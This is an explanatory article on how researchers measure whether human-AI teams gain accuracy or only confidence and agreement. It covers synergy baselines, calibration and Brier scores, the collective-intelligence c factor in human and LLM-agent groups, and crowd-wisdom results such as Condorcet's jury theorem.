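# Measuring whether human and AI teams become collectively smarter or merely more confident

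## What makes a team smarter and what makes it only more confident

A human-AI team is one or more people working on a task with an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Psychologists, management scholars and computer scientists study these teams mostly through experiments that compare how well people answer questions with known answers with and without the AI. With an AI, a team may get more answers right (accuracy), feel surer of its answers (confidence), and have members who give the same answer more often (agreement). A rise in confidence or agreement is easy to mistake for a rise in accuracy, and much of the measurement in this field is designed to distinguish them.

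The AI in many recent experiments is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and answers in ordinary language, like the models behind ChatGPT. An LLM builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes.

### Three colleagues and 20 questions

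Take an invented case. Three colleagues discuss 20 multiple-choice questions and settle on one answer to each, along with a percentage for how likely they think it is to be right. They get 10 right, and their percentages average 55%. Then they go through the same questions again with an LLM's answers in front of them. Now they get 13 right, at an average confidence of 82%. The LLM alone gets 14. (A real experiment would give the AI to a different group or use fresh questions, because a second look can help by itself. One set of questions keeps the arithmetic simple.)

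With the AI, the team answered three more questions correctly, a gain of 15 percentage points in accuracy, but still got one fewer right than the LLM does alone. The team's confidence rose by 27 points, nearly twice as much. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 5 points (55 minus 50) before it used the AI and by 17 points (82 minus 65) with it.

### What to compare the team with

Whether these colleagues became smarter depends on the baseline. Suppose each had answered the questions alone before they met, and they got 7, 9 and 11 right. The group's score of 10 after discussion is higher than the average member's 9 but lower than the best member's 11.

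In research on human groups, a group shows weak synergy when it outperforms its average member and strong synergy when it outperforms its best member. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* calculates weak synergy as the group's score minus the members' mean score, and strong synergy as the group's score minus the top member's score. For the three colleagues, the results are plus 1 and minus 1. According to *Collective intelligence in teams*, scholars often use "collective intelligence" and "team synergy" interchangeably, though others reserve "collective intelligence" for the c factor, a single statistical factor said to capture how well a group does across many tasks.

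Even comparing a three-person team with its best member doesn't account for the team's extra working hours or the better chance that at least one person knows the answer. A nominal group corrects for this. It has the same number of people, who answer separately, and a rule combines their answers without any discussion. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) attribute any gain an interacting group makes over its nominal group to the interaction, since both have the same resources.

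Suppose the rule is a majority vote, and on 12 of the 20 questions at least two of the three colleagues had picked the right option on their own. The nominal group then scores 12. By this standard the discussion did harm, because the team got two fewer answers right than it would have by counting votes.

Instead of taking a majority vote, a team can give the whole task to one member, but it then has to choose which one. Almaatouq and colleagues compare this choice to that of a manager who gives the work either to a random person or to the person with the best record. They pick the "best" individual by scores on an earlier round of tasks. This matters because a best member chosen in hindsight is partly lucky. If three people of equal ability each have an even chance on every question, they will average 10 right out of 20, but the top score among the three will average almost 12. A group that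 has to beat the hindsight winner is therefore held to a score that no manager could expect to reach by choosing in advance.

With an AI in the room there is one more baseline, the AI alone.

| Baseline | Right answers | Team without AI (10) | Team with AI (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 9 | +1 | +4 |
| Team without AI | 10 | – | +3 |
| Best member | 11 | −1 | +2 |
| Nominal group, majority vote | 12 | −2 | +1 |
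| AI alone | 14 | −4 | −1 |

The team with the AI beats every human baseline in the table but does worse than the AI alone. The same data would therefore look like a success if a paper reported only the first four rows, or a failure if it reported only the last.

The conclusion can also depend on how performance is measured. Besides solution quality, Almaatouq and colleagues measure the time a group takes and its efficiency, which is quality divided by time. If the three colleagues needed an hour to reach 13 and the LLM needed a minute to reach 14, the one-answer difference understates how far apart they are, unless the colleagues would have spent the hour anyway.

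### Augmentation and synergy

Research on human-AI teams relies mostly on two of these comparisons. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines them using the performance of the human alone (H), the AI alone (A) and the combination (T). Augmentation means that T is greater than H, and synergy means that T is greater than both H and A. In a team of several people, H is the performance of the human team without the AI. The colleagues show augmentation but not synergy, because T is 13, H is 10 and A is 14.

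Augmentation is the right test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because a human will make the decision however well the AI could do alone, and what matters is whether the AI helps that human. Elsewhere the case for synergy is strong, because if the combination does worse than one of its parts, one could simply use that part. Vaccaro and colleagues think most people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems have synergy in mind without saying so. A study that never runs the AI by itself cannot test for synergy, a point the same three researchers repeat in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and continually updated review of the field.

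A synergy score based on accuracy counts every error equally. The LLM makes six errors on the 20 questions and the team makes seven, but if one of the LLM's errors is a missed tumour and all of the team's are trivial, the team is the better choice despite its lower score. Vaccaro and colleagues make this argument about radiology and bail decisions, and suggest scores that weight errors by how serious they are. They also note that a human and an AI can together do some tasks that one of them cannot do alone, in which case there is no solo score for that one to compare with the team's.

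Better AI can increase augmentation without bringing the team any closer to synergy. If next year's model gets 18 of the 20 questions right and the team using it gets 17, augmentation rises from 3 answers to 7, but the team still scores 1 answer below the AI alone.

Dividing the 20 questions by who was right before the team saw the LLM's output shows why the team got one fewer right than the LLM. For example, both might have been right on 8 questions, only the human team on 2, only the LLM on 6, and neither on 4, which gives the humans 10 correct answers and the LLM 14. In that case, after seeing the LLM's answers, the team kept the 8 shared correct answers, adopted 4 of the 6 that only the LLM had right, and kept 1 of the 2 that only the humans had right, for a total of 13. The team gained 4 correct answers and lost 1 compared with working alone, but gained 1 and lost 2 compared with the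 LLM.

If the team had settled all eight disagreements correctly, it would have scored 16, and even seven would have been enough for synergy. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the general conditions using probabilities instead of counts, and also find that synergy depends on each side's ability to identify and correct the other's errors. No rule for choosing between the human and the AI answer can fix the 4 questions that both got wrong. The number of such questions depends on error correlation, the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same questions.

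### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Researchers use "confidence" to mean a stated probability that an answer is right. They usually collect it for each answer, but they can also ask for an estimate of the total number right at the end. A team that got 13 right and guesses 16 has overestimated itself by 3. An average confidence of 82% implies 16.4 right answers out of 20, but people asked for a total may give a different number. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metacognitive accuracy" for how closely such self-evaluations match real performance.

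Researchers can measure an LLM's confidence from its written statements ("I'm 70% sure") or from the probabilities it computed for the possible answers. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls these explicit and implicit confidence, respectively. The two can differ for the same answer, and someone chatting with the model usually sees only the written statements.

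Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Someone who states 75% confidence on many answers is well calibrated at that level if three quarters of them are right. The overconfidence gap is a cruder summary, calculated as average confidence minus the share of right answers. In the worked case, it rose from 5 points to 17.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy can be zero even when calibration is poor. Suppose a team is 90% confident in each of ten answers and 50% confident in each of ten others, and gets seven right in each batch. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the gap is zero, but the team was 20 points overconfident in the first batch and 20 points underconfident in the second. The expected calibration error avoids this cancellation. Under the definition in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication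 and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), one sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences over all the answers. For this team, the error is 20 points.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of confidence. Some papers call it metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means confidence separates the answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

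Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration, or the reverse. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a participant who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This participant has perfect discrimination but very poor calibration. A team with 65% accuracy that reports 65% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

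Measures of discrimination can also disagree with each other. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses the average confidence on right answers minus the average on wrong ones. For the participant with 100% confidence on right answers and 99% on wrong ones, this difference is one point, close to the bottom of the scale, while the AUC is at its maximum. Checking which measure each paper uses therefore helps when comparing their results.

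AUC is also harder to interpret when an AI raises accuracy, because how well confidence can separate right from wrong answers depends partly on how well the answerer does the task. Two teams may differ in AUC only because one is better at the questions. Servajean and Servajean recommend a correction from psychology, designed for tasks with two possible answers, that divides meta-d′ by d′. Here d′ measures how well someone tells the two kinds of case apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflected all the information available to the answerer, and a ratio below 1 means that they reflected only some of it.

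### The Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it for forecasters at the US Weather Bureau. For events that either happen or don't, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect forecasts and 1 for forecasts that were always completely certain and wrong. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so its scale runs from 0 to 2.

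A team's confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is right. Suppose a team is right 65% of the time but always states 80% confidence. When it is right, its confidence is off by 0.2, which is 0.04 when squared. When it is wrong, its confidence is off by 0.8, which is 0.64 when squared. Its score is therefore 0.65 × 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.64 = 0.25. If it had always stated 65%, its score would have been 0.65 × 0.1225 + 0.35 × 0.4225 = 0.2275. The answers are the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.0225 comes entirely from miscalibration.

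That difference is also the square of 0.15, the distance between 80% and 65%, and this is no coincidence. If answers are right with probability q and the team always says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right does not depend on what the team says, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, meaning that stating one's real belief is the single best strategy. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only 0 and 1 without the skill to justify it "is fooling nobody but himself". He wanted a score with this property because forecasters had been shading their forecasts to suit whatever scoring system was in force.

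When confidence varies from answer to answer, a third term appears. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits Murphy (1973) with the split:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Computing it requires grouping the answers by stated confidence. Calibration error is the squared difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged over all answers. Resolution is the squared difference between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy, averaged the same way. It has a minus sign because it rewards confidence that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Uncertainty is q(1 − q), where q is overall accuracy. Someone who always states the same probability has a resolution of zero.

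In the 20-question case, suppose that without the AI the colleagues reported 75% confidence in ten answers, seven of them right, and 35% in the other ten, three of them right. With the AI, two possibilities fit the totals equally well. In the flat version, they report 82% confidence in every answer. In the varied version, they report 90% in twelve answers, eleven of them right, and 70% in the other eight, two of them right.

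| | Without AI | With AI, flat | With AI, varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Average confidence | 55% | 82% | 82% |
| Overconfidence gap | 5 points | 17 points | 17 points |
| AUC (discrimination) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Calibration error | 0.0025 | 0.0289 | 0.0812 |
| Resolution | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.1067 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2500 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| Brier score | 0.2125 | 0.2564 | 0.2020 |

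The teams in the last two columns have the same accuracy, average confidence and overconfidence gap, but their confidence is not equally useful for finding errors. The flat team gets three more answers right with the AI, but its confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score is worse than it was without the AI. The varied team is worse calibrated than the flat one, but six of its seven errors are among the eight answers it marked 70%, so a supervisor with time to recheck eight answers would know which ones to check. If the supervisor took the 70% at face value, however, they would expect five or six of those eight to be right, when only two are.

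The faults also differ in how easy they are to repair. Given enough past answers, anyone can relabel miscalibrated numbers. Reading the varied team's 70% as 25% and its 90% as 92% would lower its Brier score from 0.2020 to about 0.12. Relabelling the flat team's 82% as 65% would lower its score to 0.2275, but no relabelling could lower it further, because all its answers would still carry the same number.

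A Brier score for confidence in one's own answers should be reported with accuracy, because it measures how well a team judges its answers rather than how many it gets right. A team that got all 20 questions wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would get a perfect score of 0. Rain forecasts don't have this problem because the forecaster can't affect whether it rains.

### Agreement

Agreement is the share of questions on which members give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right, so it can rise while accuracy stays the same or falls. Suppose the three colleagues were unanimous on 6 of the 20 questions when they answered privately, and on 18 when they could see the LLM's answers. The team is still wrong on 7 questions. The colleagues disagree on only two, so they must be unanimous and wrong on at least five.

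An AI can make a team more confident but no more accurate, even without misleading anyone who had the right answer. Campagner and colleagues list eight combinations of right and wrong answers from the human, the AI and the final decision. In one of them, all three are wrong, and the human has received what looks like a supporting second opinion. Agreement from a second source justifies more confidence only to the extent that the source would have erred on different questions. If three team members agree after reading the same LLM output, they may be supplying one judgment rather than three.

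The same caution applies to a model that agrees with itself. One way to estimate an LLM's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and see how consistent the answers are. Steyvers and Peters point out a similar theory of human confidence, in which people feel more certain when the candidate answers that come to mind are consistent. Consistency is a reasonable clue to accuracy when errors vary from one attempt to the next, but a model or person with a built-in false belief can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

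Low agreement does not show that a group is weak. When the colleagues answered separately, they were unanimous on only 6 questions, but a majority vote over their answers got 12 right, two more than the same people got right by talking until they agreed.

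## Whether groups have a general intelligence

The three colleagues in the invented case answered only multiple-choice questions, so a manager can't tell from their score whether they would also plan a project or write a report well. Psychologists can make this kind of prediction for individuals to some extent, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Charles Spearman documented this pattern in 1904, and psychologists call the factor they extract from it general intelligence, or g. The c factor is the proposed equivalent for groups.

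After two studies of 699 people, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* that groups have a general intelligence. They inferred this because groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others.

### How factor analysis works

In the first study, 40 randomly assigned groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip with limited resources and typed a difficult text under time pressure. The researchers picked tasks from every part of a standard classification of group work, so the groups would need different kinds of coordination.

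Raw scores on such tasks are not comparable (the groups averaged 11 on the puzzles and 596 on the typing). Factor analysis therefore first standardizes them, converting each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average group. It then correlates every pair of tasks across the 40 groups. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a positive one means that groups with higher scores on one task tended to have higher scores on the other. All ten pairs of the five tasks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.28.

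| Task | Loading on c | Correlation with brainstorming | with puzzles | with moral judgment | with shopping trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.32 | | | | |
| Visual puzzles | 0.73 | 0.30 | | | |
| Moral judgment | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.27 | | |
| Shopping trip | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 | |
| Typing | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The analyst then looks for a single hidden quantity that could have produced all ten correlations. The model gives each group one number, c, and each task a loading, which is how strongly scores on that task depend on c:

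standardized score = loading × c + remainder.

If the remainders for different tasks have nothing in common, the correlation between two tasks must equal the product of their loadings. The loadings in the table, which *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) lists for this study, come close to meeting this condition. For puzzles and typing, the product is 0.73 × 0.69, or 0.50, the same as the observed correlation. For brainstorming and typing, the product is 0.22 and the observed correlation is 0.13. The differences were small across all ten pairs, and a statistical test found no significant conflict between the one-factor model and the data.

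Papers in this field usually report the share of variance that the first factor explains. This factor is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from group to group. The five standardized scores have a total variance of 5. The first factor accounts for about 2.2 of that, or 43%, and the second for 18%. Woolley and colleagues point out that the first factor in individual intelligence tests typically explains 30 to 50%.

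The 43% is less impressive than it may sound, because it mostly restates the average correlation. If every pair of k tasks correlates equally at r, the first factor's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, this gives 42%. Five uncorrelated tasks would give 20%, and ten tasks with the same correlation of 0.28 would give 35%, so shares from test batteries of different lengths are not directly comparable.

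### What the 2010 studies found

After the five tasks, each group played checkers against a computer. This criterion task tested whether c predicts performance on a task not used to measure it. Groups with higher c scores did better, with a correlation of 0.52. Performance was more weakly correlated with the members' average intelligence (0.18) and the most intelligent member's score (0.13), and neither of these correlations was statistically significant.

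The second study used 152 groups of two to five people, and some of the groups did ten tasks. The first factor explained 44% of the variance and the second 20%. The criterion task was a design exercise in which groups planned and built a house, garage and pool with limited materials under strict building codes. The correlation between c and performance on this task was 0.28, about half the figure for checkers. When Woolley and colleagues put c and the members' average intelligence into the same regression, only c significantly predicted performance in both studies.

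They then looked for what predicted a high c. Groups scored higher when their members did well on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test of recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and when they had a larger share of women (0.23). The women in the sample did better than the men on the eyes test, which seemed to account for most of the link between c and the share of women. Groups scored lower when a few people did most of the talking, which the researchers measured with electronic badges in some of the groups (−0.41 for the variance in speaking turns). Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

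The argument for a general intelligence in groups has four premises:

1. Groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others.
2. One factor is enough to account for this.
3. The factor predicts performance on new tasks.
4. The factor is not just the ability of the individual members.

A critic can accept some of these and reject others. The evidence for them is also uneven.

### Do scores on different tasks correlate?

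Groups usually do have a general intelligence, though a weak one. Rowe, Hattie and Hester counted 171 correlations between pairs of group tasks in 12 samples, and 95% were positive. More than half of the 171 were between 0 and 0.30. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, report that the average correlation between tasks in that dataset was 0.27. They also object that Riedl and colleagues pooled only their own studies and left out published work by others.

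The clearest exception is Barlow and Dennis (2016), who studied 86 groups communicating online and found that only half of the correlations between tasks were positive. Typing instead of talking does not seem to explain this. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) had 36 groups work by text chat and 32 face to face, and found a first factor in both, explaining 41% of the variance for text chat and 49% for face to face. The tasks may matter more. Barlow and Dennis used only brainstorming, a shopping trip, a choice between college applicants and a more complex exercise about running a sweet factory, none of which has a strong record as an intelligence test.

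### Is one factor enough?

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples from four studies and concluded that the data did not support a general factor with much influence across a wide range of group tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

Averaging the squared loadings is a stricter measure of how general a factor is than the usual share of variance, because it counts only the variance that tasks share through the factor. For the five tasks in the table, the average is 31%. Rowe, Hattie and Hester got an average of 30% across eight samples, well below the 50% that some statisticians recommend. But they also got 30% when 85 people took an ordinary individual intelligence test, so by this measure c is weak, but no weaker than g was in that sample.

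Whether groups have a general intelligence may depend on the kind of task. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Graf-Drasch and colleagues compared earlier studies and found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, which have a clear route to one correct answer. Planning, negotiating and generating ideas needed several factors. If that is right, a group's score on puzzles would poorly predict how well it negotiates.

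In their 2024 replication, Rowe, Hattie and Munro gave 29 groups of university students two vocabulary tests, visual puzzles, a brainstorming task and a memory test based on a short film. They preferred a model with two factors, one for acquired knowledge and one for reasoning with new material, a long-standing distinction in research on individual intelligence. But the evidence for the second factor is weak. Adding it reduced chi-squared, a measure of misfit, by 3.4 (from 10.3 to 6.9), and one extra parameter normally needs a reduction of at least 3.84 to be statistically significant. Neither model fitted well by the usual standards, and 29 groups are too few to settle which is better.

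Some of the researchers behind the c factor have also moved to a more complicated model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalyzed the 22 pooled studies and found that a hierarchical model with factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning explained the data better than plausible alternatives. It did especially well in established groups, which had had time to develop ways of thinking together. If a single general factor sits at the top of this hierarchy, the data can't easily confirm it, because three factors have only three correlations among them, and a general factor with three loadings can nearly always reproduce three positive correlations exactly. A model with three separate but related abilities would therefore fit just as well.

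Rowe, Hattie and Hester found 19 samples by late 2019, 7 of them from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Every attempt by Woolley's network to reproduce the c factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. The two sets of researchers often used different tasks, which could explain some of the difference. A neutral team running the original test battery on a large sample would be more convincing than another reanalysis.

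### Does the factor predict other tasks?

The 2021 meta-analysis by Rowe and colleagues combined nine criterion tasks from eight samples, with 857 groups. Performance on the criterion tasks had an average correlation of 0.26 with c (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), so c accounted for about 7% of the differences between groups on those tasks. All but one of the samples came from Woolley and her collaborators.

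The correlations behind the average also vary widely. In one study, c correlated at 0.58 with how quickly groups learned to coordinate without talking in an economic game. The correlation was 0.25 for student team projects and 0.11 for graded group presentations. It was −0.15 for a measure of team learning over six months among 248 teams playing the video game League of Legends. A manager using a c test to select teams would need to know which of these tasks the job resembled.

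In the 2024 replication, the students' group scores did not predict a survival exercise in which they ranked 15 items by usefulness to a crew stranded on the moon (0.11). The group scores did predict grades on university group assignments (0.47), but the members' individual intelligence scores predicted them almost as well (0.40). Only 30 of the 85 students supplied grades, and they may have done those assignments with different teammates.

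Rowe and colleagues summarize three meta-analyses published since 2000, in which the average correlation between members' mean intelligence and group performance was 0.28. A few individual tests may therefore predict group performance about as well as hours of group testing, although the two lines of research use different tasks.

### Is it more than the members' ability?

In the c-factor studies, members' intelligence predicted very little of how the group performed. Woolley and colleagues combined their two studies and found that c had a correlation of 0.15 with members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the top member's. Rowe, Hattie and Hester found only five independent samples that allowed a comparison with criterion tasks. Across the 366 groups in those samples, the average correlation between members' mean intelligence and performance on the criterion tasks was 0.06.

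Individual ability may matter more to groups than it appears to in these studies. The first study had only 40 groups, so its correlation of 0.27 between c and the top member's intelligence was not statistically significant, but the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from about zero to above 0.5. Random assignment also lowers the correlation between average ability and group performance, because the averages of randomly formed groups vary less than individual scores. When 63 people did the architectural task alone, their intelligence correlated with their performance at 0.33. If average ability mattered just as much to a group of three and everything else varied as much as before, the correlation would still fall to about 0.20, close to the groups' actual 0.18. The drop from 0.33 to 0.18 is therefore weak evidence that teamwork makes individual ability less important.

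The choice of tasks also matters. Bates and Gupta (2017) used group tasks closer to standard intelligence tests and concluded that individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. In the 2024 replication, groups' scores on visual puzzles correlated at 0.69 with their members' average intelligence. Blanchard and colleagues argue that typing together, moral judgment and planning a shopping trip are not typical measures of intelligence, and that c may capture teamwork more than a cognitive ability. Woolley and colleagues could reply that real teams have to coordinate and negotiate as well as solve puzzles, so a battery that doesn't test coordination and negotiation would miss much of what distinguishes good teams. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fair sample of group work, which factor analysis can't settle.

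Evidence on how group members interact could show that c reflects more than their individual abilities. In the pooled data, Riedl and colleagues found that the collaboration process predicted c more strongly than individual skill or group composition did. But independent studies by Bates and Gupta and by Rowe, Hattie and Munro found no significant effect of the three original predictors. For social sensitivity, the correlation with total group score in the 2024 replication was 0.27, almost identical to the original 0.26, but it was not significant because there were only 29 groups. Groups with more unequal speaking turns did clearly worse in 2010 but slightly better in the replication (a correlation of 0.19).

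Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that many people score near the top of the eyes test and that it partly measures vocabulary. Some of the apparent link between social sensitivity and c could therefore be a link between verbal ability and c.

On balance, the first premise is well supported. The evidence for prediction is modest and comes mostly from one research network. It remains unclear whether a single factor is enough, or how much of that factor is the members' own ability.

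### Groups of AI agents

In *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same factor in groups made up only of LLM agents. They built 108 groups of three, five or eight agents from eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Some groups consisted of copies of one model and others mixed several. Each agent first answered a question alone, then saw the answers of the agents it was connected to and revised its own. After two or three rounds, the system combined the agents' answers into one. In some groups every agent was connected to every other, in some a central agent was connected to all the rest, and in others the connections were random.

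The groups did five tasks: answering multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, solving mathematics problems, finding legal chess moves, writing short programs, and writing sentences that included a list of 20 to 30 concepts. The average correlation between tasks was 0.55, about twice the human figure. The first factor explained 66.3% of the variance and the second explained 18.7%. The researchers then left out each task in turn and calculated the first factor from the other four. That factor correlated with performance on the omitted task at more than 0.8 in three cases and about 0.5 in the other two.

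These numbers are stronger than any from human groups, but the 108 groups are far from independent because the same eight models reappear throughout them. Woolley's first study had 120 different people in its 40 groups. The models also ranged widely in ability, and a group with strong models is likely to do well on mathematics, programming and academic questions alike, so much of the factor could reflect which models a group contained. The fit was also imperfect, since chess and writing correlated at only 0.09 and a strict statistical test rejected the one-factor model.

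Zhou and colleagues conclude that collaboration matters more than individual ability. Their best predictor was "skill congruence", the correlation between agents' ability and their number of connections to other agents. It accounted for more than half of their model's predictive power, while the agents' average ability accounted for 37%. One group included a stronger model than another group and cost 75% more to run, but had a lower general score (98.8 against 108.4). The average group scores 100 on this scale, with a standard deviation of 15.

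The connections between agents suggest a simpler explanation: some arrangements may spread the best model's answers more effectively. The same five models, arranged around a central agent, scored between 87 and 108 after two rounds, depending only on which of them was in the centre. The score was highest with the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B, in that position, where every other agent could see its answers. The arrangement clearly mattered, which is useful for designing AI systems, but this isn't evidence that the agents worked out anything together that the best one could not have worked out alone. The general scores can't resolve this, because the researchers set the average to 100 separately for groups and for individual models, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

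The factor can help in designing groups of agents. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict a group's general score from its members and connections, and added the prediction to two existing design methods. Performance rose by an average of 4.6% on tasks the methods had not been trained on.

The size of the factor would probably change with the models of late 2026. The researchers chose tasks on which the eight models averaged between 40% and 81%, which left room for groups to differ. If every group got nearly everything right, there would be few differences in score to correlate, and the factor could shrink even though all the groups had improved.

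*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a very different test. It defines collective intelligence as a group doing better than its best individual member, which the previous section called strong synergy. The researchers posted problems on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents, and watched how the agents responded. On hard reasoning questions, the network did far worse than leading models working alone. Most posts that required agents to combine scattered pieces of information got no reply, though agents that did reply often combined them correctly. The network had no assigned roles or shared goals, so the result concerns agents interacting freely, not designed teams.

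### One strong AI can look like a general factor

No one appears to have measured a c factor in teams that mix humans and AI. Such a study would give many mixed teams a varied set of tasks and check whether the teams' scores correlate across tasks, as the 2010 studies did for groups of people. The closest work estimates a person's ability alone and their ability with an AI as two separate quantities.

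Even if a study of mixed teams found a strong general factor, it would not show that people and AI had gained anything from working together, because correlations depend only on how teams differ from one another. If poor coordination lowered every team's score by ten points on every task, the correlations and the c scores would not change.

The simplest case is a set of teams that submit their AI's answers unchanged. Suppose that three teams have AIs that score 60%, 70% and 80% on every task. The teams will finish in the same order every time. One factor, the ability of the AI, will explain all the differences between them, and the people will have contributed nothing.

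A general factor can appear even when every team has the same AI. Suppose people alone answer 50% of the questions correctly on each of several tasks, and the AI answers 80% correctly. Each team uses the AI's answer on a fixed share of questions, chosen at random, and its own answer on the rest.

| | Uses AI on 20% of questions | Uses AI on 50% | Uses AI on 90% | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
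| Each original task | 56% | 65% | 77% | 50% | 80% |
| New task, AI weak | 46% | 40% | 32% | 50% | 30% |

The third team comes first and the first team comes last on every original task, so one factor again explains all the variation in their scores. All three teams show augmentation, but none shows synergy. The factor measures how often a team copies the AI, and it would seem to predict performance on new tasks well as long as the AI was better than the people at those tasks. On a task where the AI gets only 30%, the order reverses and the team with the highest c score does worst.

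If all the teams followed the same AI on every question, the c factor would disappear, apart from chance, because the teams would no longer differ, even though their scores could be far higher than before. A lower c factor in mixed teams would therefore not mean that they had become less capable, nor would a higher one mean that they collaborated better.

To fix this, researchers would have to run the AI alone on every task and report, next to any c factor, how far each team scored above or below it. Subtracting the AI's solo score from each team's result before the factor analysis wouldn't work. When all the teams use the same AI, this subtracts the same number from every team's score on a task, which leaves the correlations unchanged.

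## When a crowd's combined judgment is accurate

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a contest at a county fair in which about 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox. According to *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019), the median guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the true weight. The entrants were a nominal group, meaning that they guessed separately. Galton wanted every guess to count equally, as Madirolas and de Polavieja note in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015). The median does this because half the guesses lie above it and half below, so no higher or lower figure could win a majority vote against it.

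Researchers call this effect the wisdom of crowds, but one contest can't show how common it is. Simoiu and colleagues put 1,000 questions on 50 subjects to nearly 2,000 online workers in the US. They took the median answer for numerical questions and the most popular answer for the others. On average, the crowd's answer to a question was more accurate than about 65% of individual answers. Over all 20 questions on a subject, the crowd beat about 85% of individuals, because even the best individuals sometimes did badly and the crowd rarely did.

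A crowd's accuracy depends on how much its members know (competence), how much their answers differ (variety), whether they make the same mistakes (independence) and the rule for combining their answers. Two old mathematical results show how these factors work together.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns a majority vote by an odd number of voters between two options, one of which is right. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right and that the voters are independent, so learning that one of them was wrong tells you nothing about the others. If that probability is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

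With five voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right, five ways to choose which four, and one way for all five to be right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The majority is therefore right about 68% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, and adding voters makes it less accurate.

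| Each voter is right | 1 voter | 5 voters | 25 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

Voters who know nothing would be right half the time, so a rate of 40% means something is misleading them. People asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia may do worse than chance because they have heard of Sydney more than any other Australian city. Simoiu and colleagues cite experiments by Koriat (2015) in which discussion likewise improved accuracy when individuals were better than chance and reduced it when they were worse.

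Voters' independence matters as much as their competence. Five voters could also average 60% because they all know the answers to the same 60% of the questions and share a misconception about the rest. Their majority would then be right 60% of the time, no better than any one of them.

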